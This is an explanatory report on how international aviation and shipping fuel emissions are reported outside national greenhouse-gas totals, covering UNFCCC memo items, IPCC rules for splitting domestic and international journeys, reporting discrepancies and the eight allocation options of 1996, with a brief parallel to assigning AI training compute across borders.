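# International aviation and shipping fuel: emissions in no country's total, and what they teach about compute that crosses borders

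## What bunker fuels are and why no country's total includes them

Bunker fuels are the fuels that ships and aircraft take on for international journeys. Countries report the greenhouse gases from burning them but leave these gases out of the totals they usually measure their climate targets against. Suppose a cargo ship registered in Panama and owned by a Greek company loads 1,000 tonnes of fuel oil in Rotterdam and burns all of it on the way to Singapore. Burning one kilogram of marine fuel emits about 3,150 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2), according to the UNFCCC's *Detailed information on electricity trade and international bunker fuels* (1996), a note that the secretariat of the UN climate convention wrote for governments. The voyage therefore emits about 3,150 tonnes of CO2, most of it over open sea. The Netherlands, where the supplier sold the fuel, reports those tonnes on a separate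 line and does not add them to its total. Singapore, Panama and Greece do not add them to their totals either. Ships with ties to several countries are ordinary, and the secretariat's note describes vessels with an owner in one country, registration in another, a management company in a third and a crew from a fourth.

### Inventories, national totals and memo items

A greenhouse gas inventory is a country's regular account of the gases it emits, listed by source, such as power stations, cars, cement works and cattle. Countries submit these inventories under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Compilers measure few emissions directly. Instead, they multiply a quantity of activity, such as tonnes of fuel, by an emission factor, such as the 3,150 grams per kilogram above, and add up the entries to get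 the national total. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel on climate, publishes the methods.

By default, an emission counts toward the total of the country where it occurs. This territorial rule is practical because the government there can regulate sources such as power stations and already collects the fuel statistics. It also prevents any tonne from being counted twice.

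It also has awkward results on land. The UNFCCC secretariat's 1996 note gives the example of traded electricity. In 1993 the countries of Western Europe traded 136.9 terawatt hours with one another, about 7 per cent of what they generated. When one country burns coal to supply electricity to another, either could plausibly count the CO2 as its own. The secretariat considered assigning the emissions to the country that generates the power, or letting the two countries agree to move them to the one that consumes it. The first option required only fuel data that the industrialised countries already had and a method that the IPCC had already written. The second required the countries to exchange data and decide whether to use emissions from the actual power plant or the grid average, and no agreed method existed for that. Inventories use the first option, even though the importing country then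 doesn't account for the electricity it uses, because it assigns every tonne to a country and the calculations are feasible.

The territorial rule assigns much less of the emissions at sea to any country. The Norwegian Shipowners' Association (2026) reports that its members' ships emitted 24.7 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025 (a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect). Only 1.6 million tonnes of that arose in Norway. The association puts the European figure at 5.9 million tonnes, using 2024 data, and the majority arose outside Norwegian and European waters. Some of the remainder will have arisen in other countries' waters, but a good deal of it belongs to no territory. To include such fuel in national totals, governments would need an allocation rule, which assigns emissions to a country on some basis other than where they occur.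 Governments have discussed several such rules but have not adopted any.

The UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport* explains that countries should calculate these emissions as part of their inventories, but exclude them from national totals and report them separately. An entry reported this way is called a memo item. The rule appears in the IPCC's guidelines, in the reporting guidelines for Annex I countries (the industrialised and former Eastern bloc countries listed in the convention's Annex I) and in the transparency rules of the Paris Agreement. Emissions from domestic flights and coastal voyages stay in the total, so countries have to separate domestic from international fuel.

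Reporting bunker fuels outside national totals has a legal effect. According to the UNFCCC, Annex I countries' commitments to limit and reduce emissions do not cover these fuels because they are not counted in national totals. This made a separate exemption for ships and aircraft unnecessary.

The memo item can be large. The Netherlands, which has one of the world's main ports for ship fuel, reported 40.6 million tonnes of CO2 from bunkers for 1990. The *2025 report* (2025) from EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database, puts the country's fossil CO2 for that year at 164.8 million tonnes, excluding international transport, which it lists separately. Adding the bunkers would have raised the Dutch figure by about a quarter.

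Early reporting was patchy. The annex to the UNFCCC secretariat's 1996 note shows that only seven Annex I countries gave a separate aviation figure for 1990, and that several gave no bunker figure at all. Where the secretariat could compare national reports with fuel-delivery data from the International Energy Agency (IEA), many of the figures differed, although the two sets also covered different years. Governments may have taken less care over a figure that no target depended on, but the records do not show whether they did.

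### How much CO2 the two sectors emit

EDGAR lists international aviation and international shipping in separate rows alongside the countries. In 2024 aviation emitted 614 million tonnes of CO2, or 1.55 per cent of the world's fossil CO2, and shipping emitted 698 million tonnes, or 1.76 per cent. Together they would rank fifth among countries, behind Russia and ahead of Japan. The last column below is calculated from EDGAR's figures.

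| Year | International aviation (Mt CO2) | International shipping (Mt CO2) | World fossil CO2 (Mt) | Both sectors, share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 261 | 371 | 22,660 | 2.8% |
| 2005 | 429 | 573 | 30,016 | 3.3% |
| 2020 | 296 | 636 | 36,210 | 2.6% |
| 2023 | 571 | 712 | 39,113 | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 614 | 698 | 39,633 | 3.3% |

Emissions from both sectors grew faster than the world total between 1990 and 2024. Aviation's rose to 2.4 times their 1990 level and shipping's to 1.9 times, compared with 1.75 times for the world. Most of the difference arose before 2005. Since then, their combined share of world emissions has stayed about the same, except in the pandemic year of 2020, when aviation's emissions collapsed and shipping's barely changed.

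A chart in The Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026) gives nearly the same figure for the two sectors, 3.1 per cent of world CO2 emissions in 2024. It gives China a smaller share than EDGAR does, so it evidently uses different data.

The University of Munich's *Global CO2 emissions reach record high in 2025* reports that the Global Carbon Project, an international research group that publishes a yearly carbon budget, expected emissions from international aviation to rise by 6.8 per cent in 2025 and those from shipping to stay level. The project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 1 per cent in each sector in 2026, and attributes aviation's decline partly to reduced activity in the Middle East. Applying the 2025 percentages to EDGAR's 2024 figures gives roughly 1,350 million tonnes for the two sectors in 2025, or 3.4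 per cent of the 39.96 billion tonnes that EDGAR's *Country Fact Sheet* gives for the world that year. This estimate is rough because it mixes two sets of data.

The share also depends on which world total is used. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) counts only energy-related CO2 and gives nearly 38.4 billion tonnes for 2025. That total differs from EDGAR's by more than aviation and shipping emit combined, so a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between two published shares means very little.

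Governments had rougher estimates when they first took up the subject. In 1996 the UNFCCC secretariat estimated that international aviation and international shipping had each produced about 2 per cent of the world's CO2 in 1990. For aviation, it calculated that 138 million tonnes of fuel had produced 435 million tonnes of CO2, or 1.7 per cent of the roughly 26,000 million tonnes from all sources. For shipping, UN statistics that omitted China and Russia gave nearly 100 million tonnes of fuel, while sources with full coverage gave 150 million. The secretariat used the higher figure for its 2 per cent estimate.

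EDGAR's current estimate of CO2 from shipping in 1990 falls between the amounts implied by those two fuel figures. Its estimate for aviation, 261 million tonnes, is far below the secretariat's 435 million. The secretariat took its fuel figure from an article on the fuel consumption of the world's airlines, so the figure may include domestic flights, though that is a guess.

All these figures cover only CO2, so they understate aviation's effect on the climate. The 1996 note cites a 1994 IPCC estimate that nitrogen oxides from aircraft, which help form ozone at cruising altitude, indirectly warm the planet about as much as aircraft CO2 does.

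### The organisations and the main dates

Three UN bodies deal with emissions from bunker fuels. Under the UNFCCC, governments meet each year as the Conference of the Parties, and a standing body for scientific and technical advice, the SBSTA, prepares much of the detail. How to allocate these emissions among countries has been on the SBSTA's agenda since the 1990s.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, was established under a 1944 convention. In 1981 it set its first limits on pollutants from new aircraft engines. These limits covered nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, but not CO2.

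The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the agency for shipping. Most international rules for ships start there, including MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. IMO conventions gain legal force only through the organization's member states. Neither agency is a party to the climate convention. That convention's secretariat said in 1996 that governments would therefore still have to decide who bore final responsibility for these emissions.

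- **1992:** Governments adopt the UNFCCC.
- **1995:** The first Conference of the Parties invites ICAO and the IMO to contribute to the SBSTA's work on allocating and controlling bunker emissions.
- **1996:** The UNFCCC secretariat sets out eight options for allocation, the first of which is not to allocate at all.
- **1997:** The Kyoto Protocol calls on Annex I countries to limit or reduce bunker emissions through ICAO and the IMO. A decision of the same meeting urges the SBSTA to keep working on how inventories might include them, as the UNFCCC records.
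- **1999:** The SBSTA considers an IPCC special report on aviation, which ICAO had requested, and concludes that Annex I countries need to report bunker emissions better.
- **2016:** ICAO's member states agree on CORSIA, a scheme that requires airlines to offset part of their emissions on covered international routes.
- **2018:** The detailed rules for the Paris Agreement keep bunker fuels out of national totals.
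- **2023:** The IMO adopts a strategy that aims for net-zero emissions from shipping by or around 2050.
- **April 2025:** The IMO approves its Net-Zero Framework, a draft fuel standard with a charge on emissions. Governments later postpone the talks on adopting it to October 2026, as the European Commission notes.
- **June 2026:** ICAO and the IMO send their reports to the SBSTA's 64th session, as they have for every session since late 2009.

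### The parallel question about AI training

Limits on training AI models would raise a similar question of assignment. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Like CO2 from fuel, training compute is usually calculated rather than measured directly. A common estimate for language models is six operations times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A per-run cap would limit the training compute of any single model, wherever its developer trains it. A national compute budget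 would limit the total compute counted against one country over a period, such as a year, across all models. Both are proposals that no state is known to have adopted. Existing laws that mention a FLOP figure, such as the EU's AI Act with 10²⁵, use it to decide which developers have extra duties, not to forbid larger runs.

Suppose a company in one country rents chips from a cloud provider in a second, and the provider runs the job in data centres in a third and a fourth. Under a national budget, someone has to decide which country's budget the run counts against. If the four governments follow different rules, the same operations may count twice or not at all. A per-run cap applies to the model rather than to a country, but it can still miss a run split across borders. If the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and the company splits a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ evenly between the two sites, each host government, looking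 only at its own territory, counts 0.8 × 10²⁵ and finds no breach. To catch the run, some state has to obtain the figures from both sites, add them and have the authority to stop the company, and the cap does not specify which state that is.

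## How inventories separate domestic from international fuel

To fill in the memo item, a country has to separate international fuel from domestic fuel, even though both often come from the same supplier and the same tank. *Mobile Combustion* (Waldron, Harnisch and colleagues, 2006), the transport chapter of the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, separates the two by journey. A journey is domestic if it departs and arrives in the same country, and international if it departs from one country and arrives in another.

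The ship's flag, the airline's nationality and the distance travelled don't affect whether a trip counts as domestic or international. A Panamanian ship sailing from Marseille to Le Havre is on a domestic French voyage. A trip from San Francisco to Honolulu, nearly 4,000 km over open ocean, is domestic, while the ferry from Dover to Calais, which crosses about 40 km of water, is international.

This is still the current rule. The IPCC updated its guidelines in 2019, but *IPCC Releases Update to Its 2006 Guidelines for National GHG Inventories*, from the Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement, explains that the update supplements the older text and does not replace it. IPCC (2019) lists no refinement to the transport chapter.

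### Journeys with several legs

Many aircraft and most cargo ships make stops along the way, so the guidelines apply the test to each leg separately. If an airliner flies from Marseille to Paris, where some passengers leave and others board, and then continues to Montreal, the first leg is domestic and the second is international, even for a passenger who stays on board throughout.

Until 2006, under IPCC guidance from 2000, the Marseille leg was domestic if the airline both dropped off and picked up passengers or freight in Paris. If it only picked up more, or did neither, the whole journey was international. Compilers struggled to apply this rule. ICAO and the IMO convened two meetings of inventory and transport experts in April 2004, and according to the UNFCCC's *Methodological issues relating to emissions from international aviation and maritime transport* (2004), both groups found it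 difficult to learn who or what had got on and off at a stop. Most records cover a single segment, from one take-off to the next landing or from one port to the next. The IPCC therefore adopted the segment as its unit and judged the change very unlikely to alter the estimates much.

A country may keep using the 2000 definitions if it explains why. It may also still treat both legs of a flight as international when the aircraft stops only to refuel or to fix a technical problem, provided it has explicit data on such stops.

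### Fishing boats and armed forces

Under a separate rule for fishing, a country counts all the fuel it supplies to commercial fishing vessels as domestic, whatever flag they fly and wherever they fish. *Reporting Guidance and Tables* (Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova, 2006), the guidelines' chapter on reporting, assigns emissions from coastal and deep-sea fishing to the country that delivers the fuel. A Spanish trawler and a Greek freighter might fill up from the same barge in Las Palmas and burn the fuel on the same stretch of high seas, but Spain would add only the trawler's CO2 to its national total. Evidently, an inventory can assign emissions on the high seas to a country when governments agree on a rule for it.

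Military fuel normally counts toward the national total too, in a category for sources that fit nowhere else. The entry covers fuel delivered to the country's own forces and fuel delivered on its territory to foreign forces. If the data permit, a country can apply the civilian test and report fuel for international military journeys as a separate part of its bunkers. If it cannot split the fuel, it has to treat all of it as domestic. Ship and aircraft fuel for multilateral operations under the UN Charter, such as peacekeeping missions, goes into a separate memo item instead.

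Because of secrecy, many compilers have difficulty getting fuel figures from their armed forces. Waldron and colleagues advise them in that case to merge military fuel with another category, which keeps the national total complete but means readers can no longer see how much of it is military.

### From tonnes of fuel to tonnes of CO2

Inventories calculate these emissions in the usual way, by multiplying the fuel burned by an emission factor. For CO2, the factor depends almost entirely on the carbon in the fuel. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and a CO2 molecule a mass of 44, so a kilogram of carbon yields 44/12, or about 3.67, kilograms of CO2. The experts at the 2004 shipping meeting put the carbon content of marine fuels between 85.0 and 87.5 per cent, which gives 3.12 to 3.21 kilograms of CO2 per kilogram of fuel. For jet kerosene, Waldron and colleagues use 3.16.

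Suppose that the airliner from Marseille burns 6 tonnes of kerosene on the way to Paris and 40 tonnes on the way to Montreal. France then reports the journey like this:

| Leg | Fuel burned | CO2 | Entry in the French inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marseille to Paris | 6 t | 19.0 t | Domestic aviation, inside the national total |
| Paris to Montreal | 40 t | 126.4 t | International bunkers, memo item |
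| Whole journey | 46 t | 145.4 t | |

About 13 per cent of the CO2 counts toward France's total. Canada reports nothing for this flight. When the aircraft flies home from Montreal, Canada reports the fuel it supplies for the crossing as a memo item in its own inventory.

The difficulty lies in finding out how much fuel each kind of journey used. The guidelines offer methods at several levels of detail, which they call tiers. For aircraft:

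- **Tier 1** starts from the total quantity of aviation fuel, split into domestic and international, and multiplies each part by an average factor.
- **Tier 2** adds the number of landings and take-offs by aircraft type. The compiler calculates the fuel used below 914 metres (3,000 feet), subtracts it from the total and treats the remainder as cruise fuel.
- **Tier 3A** uses the departure airport, arrival airport and aircraft type of each flight, with average fuel consumption for that distance.
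- **Tier 3B** models the fuel burned along each flight's full trajectory, from the performance of the particular aircraft and engine.

Distance alone is a poor guide to fuel use. An Airbus A330 uses about 2,230 kg of fuel in one landing and take-off cycle, however long the flight is. If the airliner in the example is an A330, that is more than a third of the fuel for the flight to Paris and under 6 per cent of the fuel for the Atlantic crossing. A compiler who split an airline's fuel by kilometres flown would assign too little to short flights, and many domestic flights are short.

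A higher-tier method barely improves the CO2 emission factor, because kerosene contains the same carbon whichever method the compiler chooses. But it separates domestic from international flights more accurately and improves estimates of other gases, such as nitrogen oxides, that depend on the engine.

There are only two tiers for ships, and both start from fuel consumption. Tier 2 adds factors specific to the country, the fuel and sometimes the engine. Waldron and colleagues rank sources of shipping fuel data by their usual reliability, with national energy statistics first, IEA statistics second and records of ship movements near the bottom.

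### Where the split goes wrong

The emission factor contributes little of the error. Waldron and colleagues put its uncertainty at about 5 per cent for aviation, 3 per cent for heavy fuel oil and 1.5 per cent for marine diesel. A complete survey of fuel use gives the split between domestic and international to within 5 per cent. They estimate that with an incomplete survey, the domestic share of aviation fuel could be wrong by a factor of two and the figures for shipping by 50 per cent. The ranges for aviation come from an informal poll of experts, so they are only a rough guide.

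Tax records are a common substitute for a survey. Most countries tax fuel for domestic journeys and exempt fuel for international ones, so a compiler without better data can treat untaxed fuel as international. But the exemption also gives operators a reason to buy untaxed fuel for domestic use, and the experts at the 2004 shipping meeting reported that this happened in many cases. A compiler who relies on the tax records will place those domestic emissions in the memo item, and the national total will be too low.

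Airlines create a different problem by tankering, which means loading more fuel than the next leg requires. They do this when fuel at the next airport is expensive, scarce or of doubtful quality. Suppose the airline fills up in Montreal on the return journey with all 46 tonnes, enough to reach Paris and then Marseille. Canada records the sale of 46 tonnes of international fuel, and France records no sale for the Paris to Marseille leg. If both countries work from fuel sales, 19 tonnes of CO2 from a French domestic flight end up in Canada's memo item and in no country's total. If France works from flight movements instead, it adds the 19 tonnes to its own total while Canada still reports them as bunkers, so a world sum of all the entries counts them twice. Participants in the 2004 meeting on aviation thought compilers could correct for tankering by adjusting the cruise fuel figures.

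When a voyage combined domestic and international segments, the experts found it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to tell how much fuel the ship had burned on each. Fishing vessels complicate the accounting further because they generally buy fuel from the same suppliers as merchant ships.

What counts as the same country is sometimes unclear. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*, which draws on inventories submitted in 2001, notes that inventories should include overseas territories but many did not. A flight from Paris to the French island of Réunion is domestic under this rule, but a compiler who left Réunion out would class it as international. The study also raises the question of whether a flight from Copenhagen to Madrid should be domestic in the inventory of the European Union, which had joined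 the Kyoto Protocol alongside its member states.

In 1996, only seven Annex I countries gave separate aviation figures. Reporting had improved by 2001 but was still incomplete. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency found that, in that year's submissions, 16 of 32 Annex I countries reported CO2 from international aviation for every year from 1990 to 1999. Only 12 did so for domestic aviation, even though domestic flights count toward the national total.

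The study also compares the figures governments sent to the UNFCCC with the IEA's fuel statistics. The two sources agreed fairly well on each country's total aviation fuel use, but for some countries they disagreed widely on how much of it was international, as this selection shows. The last row and the negative percentages are calculated from the study's figures.

| Country | IEA (Mt CO2) | Reported to UNFCCC (Mt CO2) | Difference |
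|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56.8 | 61.0 | +7% |
| Germany | 20.5 | 16.7 | −19% |
| United Kingdom | 18.8 | 25.6 | +36% |
| Italy | 10.1 | 7.5 | −26% |
| Norway | 1.7 | 1.0 | −44% |
| Sweden | 1.5 | 2.1 | +43% |
| All 26 countries with both figures | 196.8 | 197.6 | +0.4% |

The sums are almost identical because the differences happen to cancel out, so the faulty split caused little error in this group's contribution to a world total. It would matter much more if each country were held responsible for its own bunker figure, since the British figure could be 19 or 26 million tonnes depending on the source.

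A government with an emissions target has a motive to classify ambiguous fuel as international, because doing so lowers its national total. The table shows little sign that governments were doing this. Britain and Sweden reported more international fuel to the UNFCCC than to the IEA, but Germany, Italy and Norway reported less. This is weak evidence, since the Kyoto targets had not yet taken effect and the IEA's numbers also contain errors. Some countries had told the IEA that they defined international bunkers as fuel their own aircraft used abroad, which sorts fuel by the aircraft's nationality rather than by its journey. The IEA also counts military fuel as domestic aviation, while the UNFCCC counts it in a different category.

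### Fuel sales compared with ship tracking

An estimate based on journeys would avoid some of these problems, because it does not depend on where a ship bought its fuel or whether the operator paid tax. In 2004 the experts on shipping thought that calculating emissions for the world's vast number of voyages would be "an almost impossible task", because ships had no equivalent of air traffic control and their speed changed with the weather and the schedule.

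From May 2005, Annex VI of MARPOL required a receipt for each delivery of fuel to a ship of more than 400 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume). The receipt identifies the ship and records the date, place and quantity, and the supplier keeps it for three years. The UNFCCC noted that each delivery produces only one receipt, so a country can add up the receipts without counting any fuel twice. The requirement doesn't cover fuel for navies and other non-commercial state ships. The receipts record where a ship took on fuel but not where it went next, so on their own they can't be used to separate domestic from international voyages.

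Tracking improved faster than the experts had expected. Larger ships now carry transponders that broadcast their identity, position and speed. Researchers can combine these signals with engine data to estimate how much fuel each ship burned. The IMO (2014) published both a top-down inventory based on fuel statistics and a bottom-up inventory based on ship activity for 2007 to 2012.

The IMO's Fourth Greenhouse Gas Study (2020) used two methods to divide tracked shipping emissions into domestic and international. It estimated that all shipping, including domestic voyages and fishing, emitted 1,056 million tonnes of CO2 in 2018. International shipping accounted for 919 million tonnes by the vessel-based method and 740 million by the voyage-based one.

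The vessel-based method, which the IMO's previous study also used, sorts ships by type and size. It counts all fuel burned by large ocean-going ships as international, on the assumption that they trade internationally, and fuel burned by small ferries and harbour craft as domestic. The voyage-based method uses the transponder signals to find each port call and counts the fuel burned between two ports as domestic if both are in the same country. If a container ship calls at Shanghai, Ningbo and Shenzhen before crossing to Los Angeles, the vessel-based method counts all its fuel as international, while the voyage-based method counts the fuel for the two legs along the Chinese coast as domestic.

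Journeys of this kind account for most of the 179-million-tonne difference between the two totals. The trend also depends on the method. Emissions from international shipping rose by 8.4 per cent between 2012 and 2018 on the vessel-based count and by 5.6 per cent on the voyage-based count. The voyage-based method matches the IPCC's rule, so its figure of 740 million tonnes is the better one to compare with the memo items. The vessel-based figure is still useful to a regulator that wants to know how much CO2 comes from the kinds of ship it would regulate.

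Even the lower total exceeds the estimates from fuel statistics. EDGAR, which relies on such statistics, gives 698 million tonnes for international shipping in 2024, six years later. Sellers may not report some fuel, or may report it under another heading. The tracking estimate could also be too high, because it models what engines should burn at a given speed and doesn't measure what they burned. The two totals alone are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

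### Reporting under the Paris Agreement

The early inventories came only from Annex I countries, but airlines bought a little less than a third of their international fuel elsewhere in 1999, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency. The Paris Agreement extended regular reporting to nearly all countries. Its members submit a transparency report every two years, with the first due at the end of 2024 and the second at the end of 2026. They have to use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines for the inventory. The least developed countries and small island states may decide for themselves when and how much to report.

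The agreement's transparency rules require each country to submit an inventory, but only recommend that it report bunker fuels. The rules use "shall" for the inventory and "should" for listing international aviation and international shipping as two separate entries outside the country's total, if it has the data to separate them from domestic journeys.

A country that lacks a figure can enter a code instead. Sanz Sánchez and colleagues list "NE" for emissions that occur but that nobody has estimated, "IE" for emissions included elsewhere in the inventory and "C" for confidential data merged into another entry. A table with every cell filled may therefore contain few estimates of bunker emissions. An "IE" for international shipping could mean that the country has counted bunker fuel in its national total.

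Reviewers look for such problems. *International Bunker Fuels and Multilateral Operation*, a GHG Management Institute training page for inventory reviewers, tells them to check how the country separated international from domestic fuel and whether its documentation explains the method. They also compare the bunker figures in the country's overall fuel balance and its detailed accounts, and look for breaks in the series from year to year. These checks can expose an inconsistent estimate but can't supply movement data that the country never collected.

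When the entries are sound, the memo item allows the world's emissions to be added up without assigning every tonne to a country. Sanz Sánchez and colleagues explain that bunkers are reported separately so that the national totals and memo items together cover all emissions. Each delivery should also appear only once, because only the supplying country reports the fuel.

Reporting emissions as a memo item gives a government no reason to reduce them. If airlines bought twice as much fuel in Amsterdam for flights abroad, the Dutch memo item would grow but the Dutch national total would not change. A country's total can also fall because a flight is classified differently. If the airliner from Marseille had stopped in Paris only to refuel, and France had the data to prove it, France could move 19 tonnes of CO2 out of its national total even though the aircraft had burned the same amount of fuel.

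## Eight ways to assign the emissions to countries

To count bunker emissions toward national totals, governments would have to agree on how to assign each tonne to a country. The secretariat serving the climate negotiations drew up a list of six possible rules in 1994 and a list of eight in 1996.

The choice of method determines which countries are assigned a voyage's emissions. Suppose a cargo ship sails from China to the Netherlands and burns 2,000 tonnes of fuel, which the crew took on in Singapore. A Greek company owns the ship, a Danish company operates it, and it is registered in Panama. At 3.15 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of fuel, the voyage emits 6,300 tonnes. The ship burns 15 per cent of the fuel in national waters and the rest on the high seas.

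### The six options of 1994

The first list appears in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee for a Framework Convention on Climate Change's *Allocation and control of emissions from bunker fuels* (1994). This committee of governments was preparing for the first Conference of the Parties. Its members agreed that inventories should cover bunker fuels but wanted more information, so they asked the secretariat to draw up options with ICAO and the IMO. The secretariat proposed assigning the emissions to:

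1. the country that sells the fuel
2. the country that sells the fuel, but in a separate account
3. the home country of the transport company
4. the country that registers the ship or aircraft
5. the country where the cargo or passengers are going
6. the country where the cargo or passengers came from

The secretariat suggested three criteria for choosing among the options. The first was whether governments wanted to treat bunker fuel like other fuel, by assigning its emissions to the country responsible for the economic activity that burns it. The secretariat thought that only the options based on the company and the registry did this. The second was whether the country could control the emissions it received, and the third was whether reliable data would exist.

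Assigning emissions by fuel sales had the best data, because governments already reported those sales to the UN's statistical office. But a country that sells fuel has little control over the foreign ships that buy it. Options based on the company or the registry would require entirely new statistics, and only companies from countries with reporting duties would have to supply them.

The separate account used the same sales figures and matched what the IPCC was provisionally recommending. The secretariat saw that this option gave governments little incentive to reduce the emissions, but suggested that the committee could accept it temporarily and leave a permanent decision to the Conference of the Parties. The option is still used today, as the memo item.

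The decision would have changed little for many countries, because bunker fuel would add only slightly to their CO2 emissions. But the secretariat estimated from sales statistics that including it would raise emissions from fuel by more than 50 per cent in some smaller countries with major harbours and airports.

### The eight options of 1996

At the SBSTA's request, the UNFCCC secretariat produced a fuller paper in June 1996. The paper combined assignment to the company's country and to the country of registry into one option, with the operator's country as a third variant. It also added three new options: sharing the emissions among all countries, assigning them according to the journey of the ship or aircraft itself, and assigning them to the country in whose waters or airspace they occur. The table applies the eight options to the example voyage.

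| Option | Rule | Who receives the 6,300 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No allocation | No country's total; Singapore reports a memo item |
| 2 | In proportion to national emissions | All countries, including about 1,470 t to the United States, 50 t to the Netherlands and 25 t to Greece |
| 3 | Country of fuel sale | Singapore |
| 4 | Nationality of the carrier, registry or operator | Greece, Panama or Denmark, depending on the variant |
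| 5 | Departure or destination of the vessel | China, the Netherlands, or 3,150 t each |
| 6 | Departure or destination of passengers or cargo | The same two countries, if all the cargo starts and ends there |
| 7 | Origin of the passenger or owner of the cargo | The cargo owner's country, wherever that is |
| 8 | National space | Coastal countries receive 945 t; 5,355 t go to nobody |

**No allocation** requires only an estimate of the world total. The secretariat pointed out that governments would still have to decide how far to control the emissions, and whether to use voluntary measures, taxes or standards. Those controls might need detailed data. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency notes that an emissions trading scheme would probably require airlines to report their fuel use. It also cites Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which argued in 2002 that aviation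 would have to enter national inventories if airlines could buy emission cuts from other sectors. Otherwise, two sectors could claim the same cut.

**Sharing in proportion to national emissions** is nearly as simple. Every country's total would rise by the same percentage, about 2 per cent for each sector on the secretariat's estimates for 1990. This reflects the international character of the emissions and might encourage governments to act together. The secretariat objected that it could distort the inventories of landlocked countries and of small countries with large ports. *National allocation of international aviation and marine CO2-emissions* (van Velzen and Wit, 2000) provides the 1990 national emissions used to calculate the shares in the table. These shares assign the United States almost a quarter of the emissions from a voyage with which it has no connection, and assign landlocked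 Switzerland 13 tonnes.

**Fuel sales** already determine which country counts road transport emissions, even when a driver fills up in one country and burns the fuel in the next. The data generally exist, but the secretariat saw little that the selling country could do to reduce emissions. Singapore, for example, cannot do much about the design of a Greek-owned ship that stops there for fuel, and if it taxes the fuel, the ship can buy elsewhere. Singapore supplied 10.4 per cent of the fuel oil that ships bought for international voyages in 1993, but in 1996 it had not yet joined the convention and so had no obligations under it.

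**The nationality of the carrier, registry or operator** raises different difficulties in each variant. The secretariat read the first variant as assigning emissions to the country of the company that owns the ship, so Greece would have to collect fuel figures from its shipowners every year. The secretariat objected that ownership may not reflect who benefits from a voyage. Greek and Norwegian ships often trade between other countries and rarely visit home, while Japan, the United States and Britain move large quantities of goods on foreign ships.

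If emissions go to the country of registry, Panama could start from each ship's oil record book, a log that the MARPOL convention requires, and from the data it already collects to set its fees. But countries of registry often have little direct responsibility for how the ships operate. Denmark, the operator's country, would be further removed from the data and from the main responsibility for maintenance and finance. The secretariat thought that, of the three countries, only the company's home country had the means and incentive to influence a ship's emissions through national policy.

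It was more optimistic about aircraft. Airlines usually know how much fuel they load, and an airline's home government could apply standards or taxes to the airline's flights worldwide. Without an international agreement, though, airlines from different countries would face unequal rules. In 1994, the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's secretariat had already doubted that a company's nationality would remain meaningful as airlines privatised and transport firms worked through foreign affiliates.

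**Emissions from the journey of a ship or aircraft** can count toward the country of departure, the country of arrival or both. Governments would have to break fuel use down by pairs of countries and exchange the results. The secretariat considered this feasible for long journeys but much harder for ships that make many short stops, and no method for it existed in 1996. The EU and the UK later based their own rules on journeys.

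Another objection was that this option would ignore a ship's speed. Fuel use per hour rises roughly with the cube of speed, so a ship going 25 per cent faster burns nearly twice as much each hour (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). Because it also arrives sooner, it burns about 56 per cent more over the same distance (1.25² ≈ 1.56). At that speed the example ship would burn 3,125 tonnes of fuel and emit about 9,800 tonnes of CO2, but an inventory that multiplied the distance by an average factor would still record 6,300. It would also miss any savings from slowing down, so neither government would gain from encouraging ships to do so.

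**The journey of the passengers or cargo** requires statistics on where every consignment starts and ends, matched to the fuel used to carry it, which no system collected in 1996. The 1994 paper had also noted that a final destination can be hard to identify, since goods shipped to a landlocked country must first land in another country. If a tenth of the ship's cargo continues up the Rhine to Switzerland, and origin and destination share the emissions equally, China receives 3,150 tonnes, the Netherlands 2,835 and Switzerland 315. Switzerland would then be responsible for emissions from a ship that never came near it and over which it has little influence.

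Assigning emissions by **the origin of the passenger or the owner of the cargo** requires all of this information and the identity of the owner. The secretariat found no method or precedent for it, and noted that cargo can change owners at sea. If a Chinese manufacturer sells the goods to a German retailer halfway through the voyage, the emissions could go to China, to Germany or to both. On a flight from Paris to New York, a Brazilian passenger's share would go to Brazil.

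**National space** extends the ordinary territorial rule to ships and aircraft. A compiler would have to match fuel consumption to routes. The secretariat judged the option infeasible because so much of the fuel burns over international waters (85 per cent on the example voyage).

The secretariat marked the last four options, from the vessel's journey onward, as less practical because of their data requirements or incomplete coverage.

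### Buying fuel elsewhere and changing flags

Some of these rules let companies easily move emissions from one country's account to another's without reducing them. If a rule assigns emissions to the country where fuel is sold, companies can buy their fuel in another country. Ships have large tanks and can refuel at any convenient point in their schedule. The UNFCCC secretariat reported that fuel could account for more than half of a ship's operating costs and that prices varied considerably between ports, and even within a single port.

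If Singapore taxed ship fuel to keep its new, larger total down, the owner could have the ship load the 2,000 tonnes of fuel for the return trip in Rotterdam, before it leaves for China. All 6,300 tonnes of emissions would then move to the Dutch total. The ship would emit slightly more overall because it would carry the extra weight to China. If it bought the fuel in a country without an emissions target, no target would cover those emissions.

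Airlines can do less tankering, because the extra weight increases fuel consumption. They do it mainly on short flights, where an aircraft may carry enough fuel for several stops.

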